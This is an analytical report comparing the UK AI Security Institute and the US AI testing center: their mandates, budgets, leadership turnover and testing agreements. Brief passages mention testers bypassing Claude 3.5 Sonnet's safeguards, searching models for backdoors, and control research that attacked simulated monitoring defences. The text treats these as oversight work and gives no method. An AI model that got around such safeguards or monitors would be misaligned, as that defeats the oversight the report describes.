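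Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more worried about the partnership with the defence laboratory. Khlaaf (2025) welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate the dangers of using advanced AI in defence, where models can leak sensitive data or be vulnerable to cyberattack. But Khlaaf warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could lead to such systems being approved before they were ready, and said that evaluators must be insulated from partnerships with industry. The government's press release had announced a new agreement with the AI company Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. A separate government unit negotiated that agreement, but the same minister was responsible for the unit and the institute.

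The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained that too little had changed. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would help people adopt AI, and thought the government had instead committed further to "narrow AI risk". The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) interprets the new name as a broader mandate that covers both safety and security, although the founding paper had already included both.

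The government said that other parts of DSIT dealt with bias. Kyle pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of solutions to bias and discrimination, and to the department's work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that organisations adopt AI responsibly. These programmes answer the charge that the government had abandoned the subject, but they only partly replace what the founding paper had promised. As Kyle described them, neither involves testing the most advanced models for bias, which the institute had the staff and access to do. The government's reply also became weaker in July 2026, when the government abolished DSIT. Its fact sheet assigns the institute to the Cabinet Office but does not list a new department for the bias programmes.

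### Label, emphasis or mandate?

The renaming was mostly a change of emphasis, though the institute's mandate was cut in one place, by removing bias. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, but its purpose and main research stayed largely the same. In November 2026, the mission on its government page was to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (Clark, 2025), a minister's answer to Parliament, gives almost the same purpose. Neither version contains the word "safety" or "security".

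How Kyle made the change matters more for the institute's future than the change itself. His letter to Onwurah reads as a report of decisions he had already made. He wrote "I have therefore instructed the Institute" to test models from every source, and "I have also launched a new criminal misuse team". Parliament heard the details ten days after the announcement and did not vote on them. Kyle kept the research on loss of control, but he could have dropped it in the same letter.

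## What changed at the US institute between 2023 and 2026?

American officials had the same freedom as Kyle and changed more. The US institute lost the presidential order behind it, was renamed twice and was given a new list of tasks, including resisting foreign regulation. It stayed in the same standards agency, received much the same funding from Congress and kept testing models for the same dangerous abilities. In 2026, control of the institute began to move from the Commerce Department to the White House.

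### Why the institute outlived its order

Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. Among other things, Biden's order required the Commerce Department and NIST, the department's standards agency, to write guidelines for testing advanced models. Two days after he signed it, the administration announced an institute within NIST to do such work.

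News reports disagree on whether the order created the institute. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) says it did, while Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, writes that the Commerce Department created the institute at Biden's direction. Mitchell's account is more accurate, because the order gave tasks to NIST without mentioning an institute.

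Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended its instructions, including a duty on developers to report on their most powerful models. But the Commerce Department did not need the order to keep the institute open. Acts of Congress already allowed NIST to study how to measure AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards, and Congress had let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute. OpenAI and Anthropic had also agreed voluntarily in 2024 to cooperate with the institute on testing.

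The law explains why the institute did not disappear automatically, but not why the new administration kept it. Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, could probably have closed the institute about as easily as he renamed it. Officials seem to have found it useful. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presents the center as a way to use the department's expertise to understand rapidly developing American and foreign AI systems and find threats in them. In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan gave the center more work, including research on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points.

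### Three versions of the mandate

The November 2023 announcement gave the institute a wide mission. It would write guidelines and benchmarks, evaluate dangerous capabilities, and prepare technical guidance for regulators on issues such as labelling AI-generated content, discrimination and privacy. In March 2024 its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described the aims as reducing the risks of models and using watermarks to tell synthetic content from real, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

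In its statement of 3 June 2025, the Commerce Department replaced this mission with six tasks. NIST lists the same six on its page for the center, which uses the center's autumn 2026 name.

| Subject | Founding mission, 2023–24 | Commerce statement, June 2025 | NIST page, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Part of a general task to evaluate dangerous capabilities | Main examples of "demonstrable risks" | Same |
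| Guidelines and voluntary standards | For safe and trustworthy AI | For the security of AI systems | Same |
| Labelling AI-generated content | Prominent | No mention | No mention |
| Discrimination and privacy | Guidance for regulators | No mention | No mention |
| Adversaries' AI systems | No mention | Two of the six tasks | Same |
| Foreign regulation | Talks with allies on a level playing field for companies | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" | Same |
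| International standards | Cooperation with other countries | "U.S. dominance" | Same |

Testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks survived because it already had support from both administrations. In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum that made the institute the government's main contact with AI developers for voluntary testing and gave it the task of checking whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 statement gives the center almost the same role, as industry's "primary point of contact" for testing. Working methods also survived. NIST (2026) reports that developers who signed new testing agreements that May often hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that experts from across government give feedback through TRAINS, a taskforce the institute set up in November 2024, under Biden.

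Biden's 2024 memorandum also asked for tests of whether models could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, a subject missing from the later lists. The 2025 statement mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with adversaries' systems. The list of risks begins with "such as", so the center may still test American models for autonomous malicious behaviour, although no one has instructed it to.

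The tasks that concern other countries changed most. The center now has to compare American and adversary systems, track the adoption of foreign systems at home and abroad, and search adversaries' models for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave. It also has to represent American interests against foreign rules. This partly continues earlier work, since the institute under Kelly had already talked to allied governments about fair conditions for companies. But trying to stop governments from regulating American products is a different job from looking for common ground with their institutes.

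Lutnick's explanation for the change does not fit the center's list of new tasks very well. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had no power to regulate or censor anyone, and the new tasks concern national security more than the old ones did. The word "safety" appears in the statement only in the institute's former name. As Axios noted, the center kept testing models even though many people had expected a turn from safety to faster AI development.

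The second renaming hardly changed the center's task list. It followed Trump's September order on the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House announced together with an accord with AI companies, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). In the list, "SI" replaced "AI", and "NIST staff" replaced a named laboratory. The rest repeats the June 2025 statement almost word for word. The list still refers to the Department of Defense, although the administration had preferred "Department of War" for a year. This looks like a search-and-replace, and the new name probably came from the president's order rather than a review of the center's work.

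### A small and steady appropriation

Congress provided that NIST could spend up to $10 million on the center in fiscal year 2026. The amount is the same as under Biden, so it is worth less after inflation, but neither the revocation of the order nor the first renaming reduced it.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the Associated Press (AP) story of 8 November, puts the center's $10 million at about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written in mid-2026, puts the British budget at almost six times the center's. The two figures are compatible because Transformer also counts half of a $10 million loan that the center receives over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a government fund for agencies' technology projects. This brings the center's money for the year to about $15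 million.

The British government planned £60 million a year from 2026/27, which is about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound, or eight times the American appropriation. The previous year's £66 million is about $88 million, almost six times $15 million. If the further £120 million that the Treasury announced in 2026 falls within the same four-year plan, the British average rises to £90 million a year, or about twelve times the American figure without the loan and eight times with it.

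A low budget may have helped the center to survive, because closing it would have saved almost no money. It also makes the center depend on others, because an agency with $10 million cannot easily buy the computing power or hire the specialists it needs for large tests. A minister who wants the center to do less does not have to cut its funding.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while the government implemented an executive order of 2 June. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's report, the officials included Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director. The center would continue to test models and share results with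 other agencies.

The reported reason was concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of what a model can do might help an attacker. The June order had also assigned classified tests of models' cyber abilities to the Treasury and two security agencies, and officials may have wanted to settle what was secret before releasing anything else. Some officials thought the order assigned a new group work that the center already did. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the Journal that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda, but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

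Two letters from members of Congress followed, showing that both parties took the report seriously. They are not independent confirmation of it, because both cite the Journal's article. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote on 26 June that published findings help researchers and businesses, for instance by steering them away from unsafe Chinese models. He asked the administration to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He addressed the letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and sent only a copy to Lutnick, whose department contains the center, so he evidently thought that the White House could lift the pause.

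Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. He asked him to justify the reported block on assessments and the removal of information about testing agreements. Transformer had reported that in May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a section of its website about agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Khanna's main complaint, which was narrower than Budd's, was that the center had reportedly stopped publishing its findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

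### What stopped and what continued

The AP's November report that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is wrong if taken literally. NIST lists several publications from after the reported instruction, including three assessments of particular models.

| Type of publication | Before June 2026 | From June to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of Chinese models | Several DeepSeek models | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 |
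| Propaganda and censorship in Chinese models | Part of the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation | Reportedly stopped |
| Reports devoted to an American model | Joint testing with the UK institute in late 2024 | None on NIST's list |
| Guidance and research on methods | Reports on statistics and on monitoring models after release | Draft guidance on measuring uplift; practices for handling incidents |

The first of the three assessments, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), came out on 17 July, less than six weeks after the Journal's story. The Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The center finished its assessment on 8 July. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The model's safeguards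 let it help build cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed on 23 July, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model. The two institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average. The assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared on 17 September, according to Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

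The center therefore still publishes results about American models, but only for comparison with Chinese ones. The assessment of GLM-5.2 names GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, while the text on Kimi K3 gives the American results as averages for an unnamed group. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards for the comparison. A reader can learn from the Kimi K3 text roughly how far ahead American models are, but not which of them is most dangerous or how well its safeguards work, and those questions matter more to most Americans.

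NIST lists no report devoted to an American model since the joint tests at the end of 2024, when Biden was still president, so the gap began about eighteen months before the reported pause. The Trump administration had never had a regular series of public reports on American models for the instruction to interrupt, though the instruction may have stopped reports that the center was preparing. The UK institute publishes such reports, including one on its December 2026 test of two OpenAI models.

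Fear of misuse cannot fully explain this pattern, because it would apply at least as strongly to a detailed report on a downloadable Chinese model with weak safeguards, which attackers can run themselves. Two other explanations fit better. First, reports on Chinese models serve the tasks the center was given in June 2025, which include assessing adversaries' systems and following international competition. Second, American companies give the center access voluntarily and may not want it to publish what it finds when their models' safeguards are removed, whereas it needs no permission to test a model it can download. The published documents do not show which explanation mattered most to officials.

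Khanna's complaint about propaganda findings is consistent with what the center published in July. NIST's summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment covers abilities, safeguards and security, but not censorship. The report on Kimi K3 covers only cyber abilities. Under the AI Action Plan, the center was to publish evaluations of Chinese models' political content only "as appropriate", so leaving them out did not violate the plan. But the omission suggests that including a task in a presidential plan gives little assurance that the public will see the results.

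The center has continued to issue guidance. It is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", or how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something. It has also published practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of models. That topic goes beyond the cyber, biological and chemical risks in its task list, which suggests that the staff still have some room to choose their subjects.

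### From the Commerce Department towards the White House

The earliest reported step came in about April 2026, when Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the center jointly with him, according to an unnamed senior Commerce Department official quoted by the news site The Information. In the same month, the White House removed the center's new director after four days. If the official's account is accurate, Lutnick had already agreed to share control before Cairncross helped to stop the reports in June.

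In October Trump set up another centre of authority. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that the group would include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also became the administration's "AI czar", responsible for coordinating federal work on AI.

On 12 October Reuters relayed a further report from The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official, again unnamed, said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the president's staff made decisions on AI. Neither the White House nor the department immediately commented.

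The AP reported a more modest change in November. Two former government officials, who wanted to remain anonymous to protect current staff, said that people at the center "recently were asked to informally report" to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The AP's sources did not say whether the three officials had moved, and they may have been describing a looser version of the October plan.

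No published order or agreement sets out the new arrangement, and NIST still presents the center as its own. The case for a shift in control therefore depends on unnamed sources, including a serving Commerce official, a serving White House official and two former officials. These four have different interests but describe a move in the same direction. Budd's choice of addressees in June also suggests a shift. The shift is therefore likely, but it is unclear how much day-to-day direction the White House now gives.

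Critics told the AP that closer ties could politicise the center's judgements on cybersecurity and biological weapons, or lead officials to play down findings the technology industry disliked. Others thought being closer to Trump might bring the center more prominence and money. Both possibilities are realistic for an office that Transformer described as sidelined, with little influence over the decisions its tests were meant to inform.

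The center was already less independent than the AP's description of it as an "independent division" of the Commerce Department suggests, because a cabinet member appointed by the president could rewrite its tasks by announcement. Under the reported arrangement, it moves to different political superiors, but it may still lose some independence in practice. NIST has long published technical work, while the National Cyber Director's office deals with security and has more reason to keep things secret. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the office recently refused to release key documents on the government's voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

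An invitation and a few requests seem to have been enough to change the institute, but changes at the Federal Reserve required more. Trump had to sign and publish an executive order to bring the Fed's bank rules under White House review, and his attempt to dismiss one governor went to the Supreme Court.

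## How much does an institute's durability depend on its leaders and staff?

Ministers could redirect both the British and US institutes with a letter or an announcement, yet much of the testing continued. One possible reason is that experienced staff kept doing it. In Britain, several senior people who were at the institute in 2023 still worked there in late 2026, and the two directors who left went to other government jobs. Leadership of the US institute has been much less stable. Four named people have run it since February 2024, one for at most four days, but its testers have continued to produce assessments.

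### Can people stand in for legal protection?

Experienced staff may protect an institute's work because a minister cannot quickly replace their knowledge of how to run the tests or their contacts in AI companies and foreign governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute's access to models rests on companies' goodwill. Some of that goodwill is personal, because a company that hands over an unreleased model is trusting particular people to keep it secret.

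Personal contacts with counterparts abroad also matter, as Slaughter argued about regulators. In September 2025 the British and American governments promised to deepen the partnership between their institutes, partly by exchanging staff, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK institute, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that people in government who use their freedom to produce results tend to get more of it. He thought that friction with the rest of government had in many ways fallen over time.

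The opposing argument is that people without protection from dismissal are the easiest part of an institution to remove. Cutting a budget involves a finance ministry or a legislature, but replacing a director may take only a superior's decision. Specialists can also leave for better-paid jobs. Long service does not prove independence, whether in an institute's leaders and staff or in a central bank governor.

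An institute can preserve some of its knowledge when staff leave. The UK institute publishes Inspect, its software for testing models, so a newcomer can use it without having met the people who wrote it. A company's trust in those people is harder to pass on to their successors.

### The American directors

Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, chose Elizabeth Kelly, who had been a special assistant to the president for economic policy, as the first director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute. NIST dates the appointment to 7 February 2024. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* also names Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser, as chief technology officer. The department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists five people Raimondo added later, including Paul Christiano as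 head of AI safety and Mark Latonero as head of international engagement.

Kelly left on 5 February 2025, sixteen days after Trump's inauguration. Under her, the institute had reached its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and begun working with foreign counterparts, according to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2025). Because she had come from Biden's White House, she was unlikely to stay long under Trump, whether or not anyone asked her to leave.

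Two weeks later, after news reports of planned layoffs at NIST, Meyer (2025) wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that the institute seemed "effectively done for". That was premature, but NIST's leadership was also unsettled. Axios (2025) reported that Craig Burkhardt was its acting director, a role he could hold for only 210 days. NIST's chief financial officer, chief counsel and head of standards coordination also held their posts on an acting basis in June 2025, when the agency told its advisers about the institute's first renaming. The Senate did not confirm a new NIST director, Arvind Raman, until 18 May 2026, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026).

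In April 2026, fourteen months after Kelly's departure, the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center. Accounts of what happened next differ. According to the Washington Post, as summarized in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), Burns started work on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday, 23 April. Mitchell reported in the Daily Signal the same day that Burns was still being onboarded when the department chose Chris Fall instead. A correction to Mitchell's story withdrew an earlier statement that Burns would leave the center.

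Both accounts could describe the same four days, because a new employee may start work before completing the formalities. More importantly, they disagree over who made the decision. The Post's sources blamed the White House, while a Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had decided to "move in a different direction". The likely reason was that Burns's last employer was Anthropic, which was then in a legal fight with the administration. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, relays the Post's report that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked there.

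The British government had dealt with a financial tie to Anthropic by agreeing conditions. Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's first chair, held shares in the company when he was appointed in June 2023. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) records that he sold them at the price on the day he became chair, so that he would not profit from later events. He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest. Britain had no comparable dispute with Anthropic, so its ministers had less reason to object to him.

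Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned in July after about three months. According to a Commerce official quoted in Axios' *Scoop*, the appointment was always meant to be temporary. But in April the Commerce Department had announced Fall as the center's "next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring. Raman became acting director while continuing to run NIST. The department expected to announce a successor within weeks, but the center still had no permanent head on 8 November, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News that day.

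### The British directors

The British changes were fewer and less abrupt. Hogarth became chair of the taskforce on 12 June 2023 and stayed through its conversion into an institute, the 2024 election and the renaming. His first term lasted eighteen months. DSIT's records list a second period, from December 2024 to December 2025, as two appointments, one under each of the institute's names. He kept his job at the investment firm Plural throughout.

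Oliver Ilott, the founding director, ran the institute day to day. In August 2025 he became interim director general for AI in DSIT, still with responsibility for the institute, according to the government page *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. His successor therefore reported to a department whose senior AI official already knew the institute's work and staff.

That successor was Adam Beaumont, former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. He started as interim director in September 2025. At about the same time, Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary, and Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, began to split her time between the institute and a new job as the prime minister's AI adviser. In *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, Hersey (2025) saw Beaumont's appointment as a further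 step towards security and away from safety.

In August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete became director (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). De Zoete had led the work of setting up the institute as Sunak's AI adviser, but he left government in July 2024 (Oxford Martin School, *Henry de Zoete*). The Labour government brought him back in March 2026 as a part-time AI and investment adviser, this time as a civil servant. Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026) describes him as a former ally of leading Conservatives. Labour ministers were evidently willing to overlook those ties, but the institute had gone two years without him.

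The institute had more continuity below the director. Nate Burnikell was head of safety in the 2023 taskforce, later helped to run the institute's research, and became its chief strategy officer in August 2026, according to the government biography *Nate Burnikell* and UKTN. The AI Security Institute's November letter to Burnham went out in his name and de Zoete's. Leung became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

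Other senior people have left. Irving started in April 2024 and announced in 2026 that he would return to California for family reasons and set up an alignment research non-profit. He planned to continue advising the institute. Brigit Goebelbecker, who had worked on the institute's strategy for two years, left to run a charity in October 2026, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*.

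Some of this continuity has a legal basis, although no statute protects the institute itself. The British civil service recruits on merit, and most officials keep working when a new party takes office. Ilott and Burnikell were career officials who could serve Labour as they had served the Conservatives. The United States also has career civil servants, but a new president usually replaces many senior officials. The contrast between the two institutes may therefore owe more to government employment rules than to anything either institute did.

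### Staff numbers, pay and contracts

The UK institute had about 200 staff in June 2026, more than 100 of them in technical jobs, according to the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, an advertisement for the post that de Zoete later filled. Goebelbecker's new employer describes growth from "dozens to hundreds" during her two years at the institute. Most of the staff must therefore be fairly new, since if an institute grows from 50 people to 200, three quarters of them are newcomers even if nobody leaves. The institute's continuity depends largely on a small group of early employees who pass on what they know.

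The US center is smaller. The AP reports that it has "experienced departures" but doesn't say how many people have left or how many work there. The center's $10 million budget sets a rough limit on its size. If each employee cost $200,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads, the whole budget would cover 50 people and leave nothing for computing. At that size, losing five specialists would cut the staff by a tenth.

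The advertised salary for the British institute's director was £100,000 to £162,500. The employer also pays 28.97% of salary into a pension, which adds about £29,000 at the bottom of the range and £47,000 at the top. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute has attracted leading technical specialists despite paying less than private companies. Irving, for example, stayed as long as he did because he valued access to senior decision-makers and research that could influence policy directly, and because he found more room for independent research than he had expected when he left Google DeepMind. A government that curtailed such research would therefore weaken one of the institute's main ways of keeping staff.

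Contracts do little to keep a director in place. The advertisement for the new director gives a minimum stay of three years, but this is "an expectation only" and binds neither side. Even if ministers respect it, three years is shorter than the longest possible British parliament and less than half of a Bank of England governor's eight-year term. The director and the chief research officer lead the institute as equals, which should reduce the effect of either one's departure unless they leave together.

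### The turnover rate

The turnover rate, the number of changes of head divided by the years observed, allows a rough comparison with central banks. For both institutes, the figures below cover the 2.8 years from Kelly's appointment on 7 February 2024 to 5 December 2026. Only directors count as heads, which excludes Hogarth and the British chief research officer.

The result depends on how one treats interim heads. The wider count includes every change in who was in charge, but treats the American interim period of 2025–26 as if one person had led the center throughout. The narrower count includes only changes from one regular director to another. Fall counts as a regular director because the department announced him as one.

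| Institute | Changes including interim heads | Rate per year | Changes between regular directors | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.35 |
| US, counting Burns | 4 | 1.42 | 2 | 0.71 |
| US, leaving out Burns | 3 | 1.06 | 1 | 0.35 |

All these rates are above the threshold of 0.20 to 0.25 changes a year that Cukierman and colleagues proposed for central banks. On the wider count, the US institute has replaced its head more often than even Argentina's central bank, which averaged 0.93 changes a year.

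News reports also differ on how many times the American center has changed leaders. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* says the administration had lost three testing chiefs in about a year, but names only Burns and Fall. MeriTalk counts two leadership changes in three months. If more than one person led the center during the interim period, the turnover rate on the wider count would be even higher.

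The comparison is weak because it covers only 2.8 years. One change in that time gives a rate of 0.35 and no change gives zero, so an institute cannot score near the central bank threshold. Chance also has a large effect. A central bank that changed its governor at random, on average once every five years, would have at least one change in 43% of 2.8-year periods and at least two in 11%. The British figures could therefore easily come from an institution whose long-run turnover is no higher than a stable central bank's.

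The US institute had one or two changes if related changes are counted together, and chance could explain that fairly easily. Counting each change separately makes the American record look much harder to explain by chance, because four or more changes would happen only about 0.3% of the time. But that figure assumes the changes were independent, and they were not. Appointing an interim head creates the need for another change, so one departure counts twice. Burns's removal and Fall's appointment were also parts of a single episode.

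The figures also omit people's reasons for leaving. Ilott stayed for thirteen months after the British election and was then promoted, whereas Kelly left within weeks of the change of US president. The same administration appointed Burns and Fall and was still in office when they left. Neither stayed long enough to plan beyond the summer.

A normal British career pattern would also score poorly on this measure. If every director left after the three-year minimum, the turnover rate would be 0.33 a year, even without political interference.

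### Did the work continue when the top changed?

The US center completed several pieces of work during its most turbulent months. Developers signed new testing agreements shortly after Burns's removal. The center published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three days before news of Fall's resignation and its assessment of Kimi K3 three days after. Its assessment of GLM-5.3 followed under Raman. TRAINS, the testing taskforce set up under Kelly, was also still active.

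The institute's researchers continued to work with Anthropic despite a political dispute between their superiors and the company's. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. Anthropic has an interest in that verdict, but the testing is notable because the White House had reportedly removed a director that spring over his links with the company.

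The British evidence covers a longer period and more kinds of work. Inspect, first released in 2024, remained in use under three directors. The Alignment Project, which began before Ilott's promotion, had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 research teams by June 2026, when Beaumont was in charge. This is evidence against the prediction that a director from an intelligence agency would move the institute away from safety, although Beaumont may have changed the balance of work in ways the public cannot see.

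Research on AI control also outlasted changes in the team. The institute's original group on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, split into several teams as the subject grew. When the control research began, no developer had working defences to examine, so staff built simulated ones and attacked them. By the time Irving left, OpenAI and Anthropic had deployed systems to monitor their models for signs of misbehaviour. In December 2026, under de Zoete, the institute was still publishing on how well such monitoring works.

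Staff continuity in Washington preserved less than this list of projects suggests. The center's staff could keep testing after the reported instruction of June 2026, but could not decide whether to make the results public. A permanent director with the Commerce Secretary's confidence might have been able to contest the instruction or ask for a larger budget. Fall, who was in office at the time, left six weeks later, and Raman also has a whole agency to run. Experienced staff can keep the tests going under a weak or absent director, but they have little power to defend the center's mandate.

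## Did a place inside a ministry bring influence and access to models?

An institute that cannot protect its mandate may still gain from being close to ministers if ministers help it get access to unreleased models and act on what it finds. The US institute had testing agreements with two companies in 2024 and with five by May 2026, so its access grew after the Trump administration changed the institute's mandate. Its influence is harder to establish. A month after the latest agreements, a presidential order gave security agencies the lead in testing the most capable models.

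### What closeness offers and what it costs

A ministry can set up a unit without waiting for a legislature, as the British and American governments did in 2023. Government testers can also draw on secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon, they need people who know how such weapons work, and many of these experts work for the state. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the newest agreements support testing in classified settings.

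Companies benefit from dealing with one office that can speak for the government. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents the company's work with the American and British institutes as a way to combine government expertise with Microsoft's engineering experience and to build public trust in AI. By August 2026, OpenAI had asked American policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to ABC News.

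A ministry can also make testing part of a larger deal with a company. The British government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian AI company Cohere, which the AI Security Institute says all include commitments to work with the institute. A separate agency with nothing else to offer might find it harder to get such commitments. But ministers who want a company's investment or technology also have a reason not to embarrass it.

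A company that grants access voluntarily can reduce or end it after a report it dislikes, and testers who expect this may soften what they write. Superiors can also keep findings from the public, as White House officials reportedly did when they told the center to pause public reports in June 2026.

Evaluators also do not need to be part of government to get access to models. OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test early versions of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, eight months before either institute existed. A ministry mainly adds secret expertise and the authority to deal with companies on the government's behalf.

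### How access grew

British access to models began with a political promise. In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early or priority access to their models for safety research. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute began evaluating the most advanced systems that November. But Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not yet let the institute test their newest models before release.

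The American institute put its arrangements in writing, signing a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to each company's major new models before and after release, and joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

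The announcement gives no end date or rules for withdrawing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding, so either side could presumably stop cooperating at any time.

Both agreements continued after the change of president, though MeriTalk reports that the center renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 the center announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover testing before release, assessment afterwards, and research. NIST describes them as flexible enough to allow a rapid response to advances in AI. As before, the center announced neither a duration nor exit terms. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

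The new mandate may have made this growth easier, since an administration hostile to "safety" rules could still support tests for national security, but events probably mattered more. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) linked the White House's new interest in testing to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials that spring. Companies also had more reason to want the government's advice once their models could do serious damage.

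### What the two institutes learned by testing together

The British and American institutes shared results before they tested models together. In June 2024 the UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with the US institute, under a partnership the two governments had signed in April. That November and December the institutes published the results of joint pre-deployment tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both sets of tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development.

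The Claude test also covered safeguards, and the testers got around the built-in ones in most cases. Anthropic had released the model about four weeks before the institutes published these results. This is only weak evidence that the company ignored the institutes, because the model's dangerous abilities were still limited and weak safeguards were common across the industry. But people deciding whether to use the model at its release could not read the results.

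The institutes' joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows why testing agreements are valuable. The institutes had no agreement with its developer, Moonshot, and NIST says the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to selected cyber tests. They estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark, so the margin of error was wider than for other models, which were scored on more tasks in more areas.

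They published the assessment four days before Moonshot's own deadline for letting anyone download the model, early enough to warn companies and other governments.

### Order 14409

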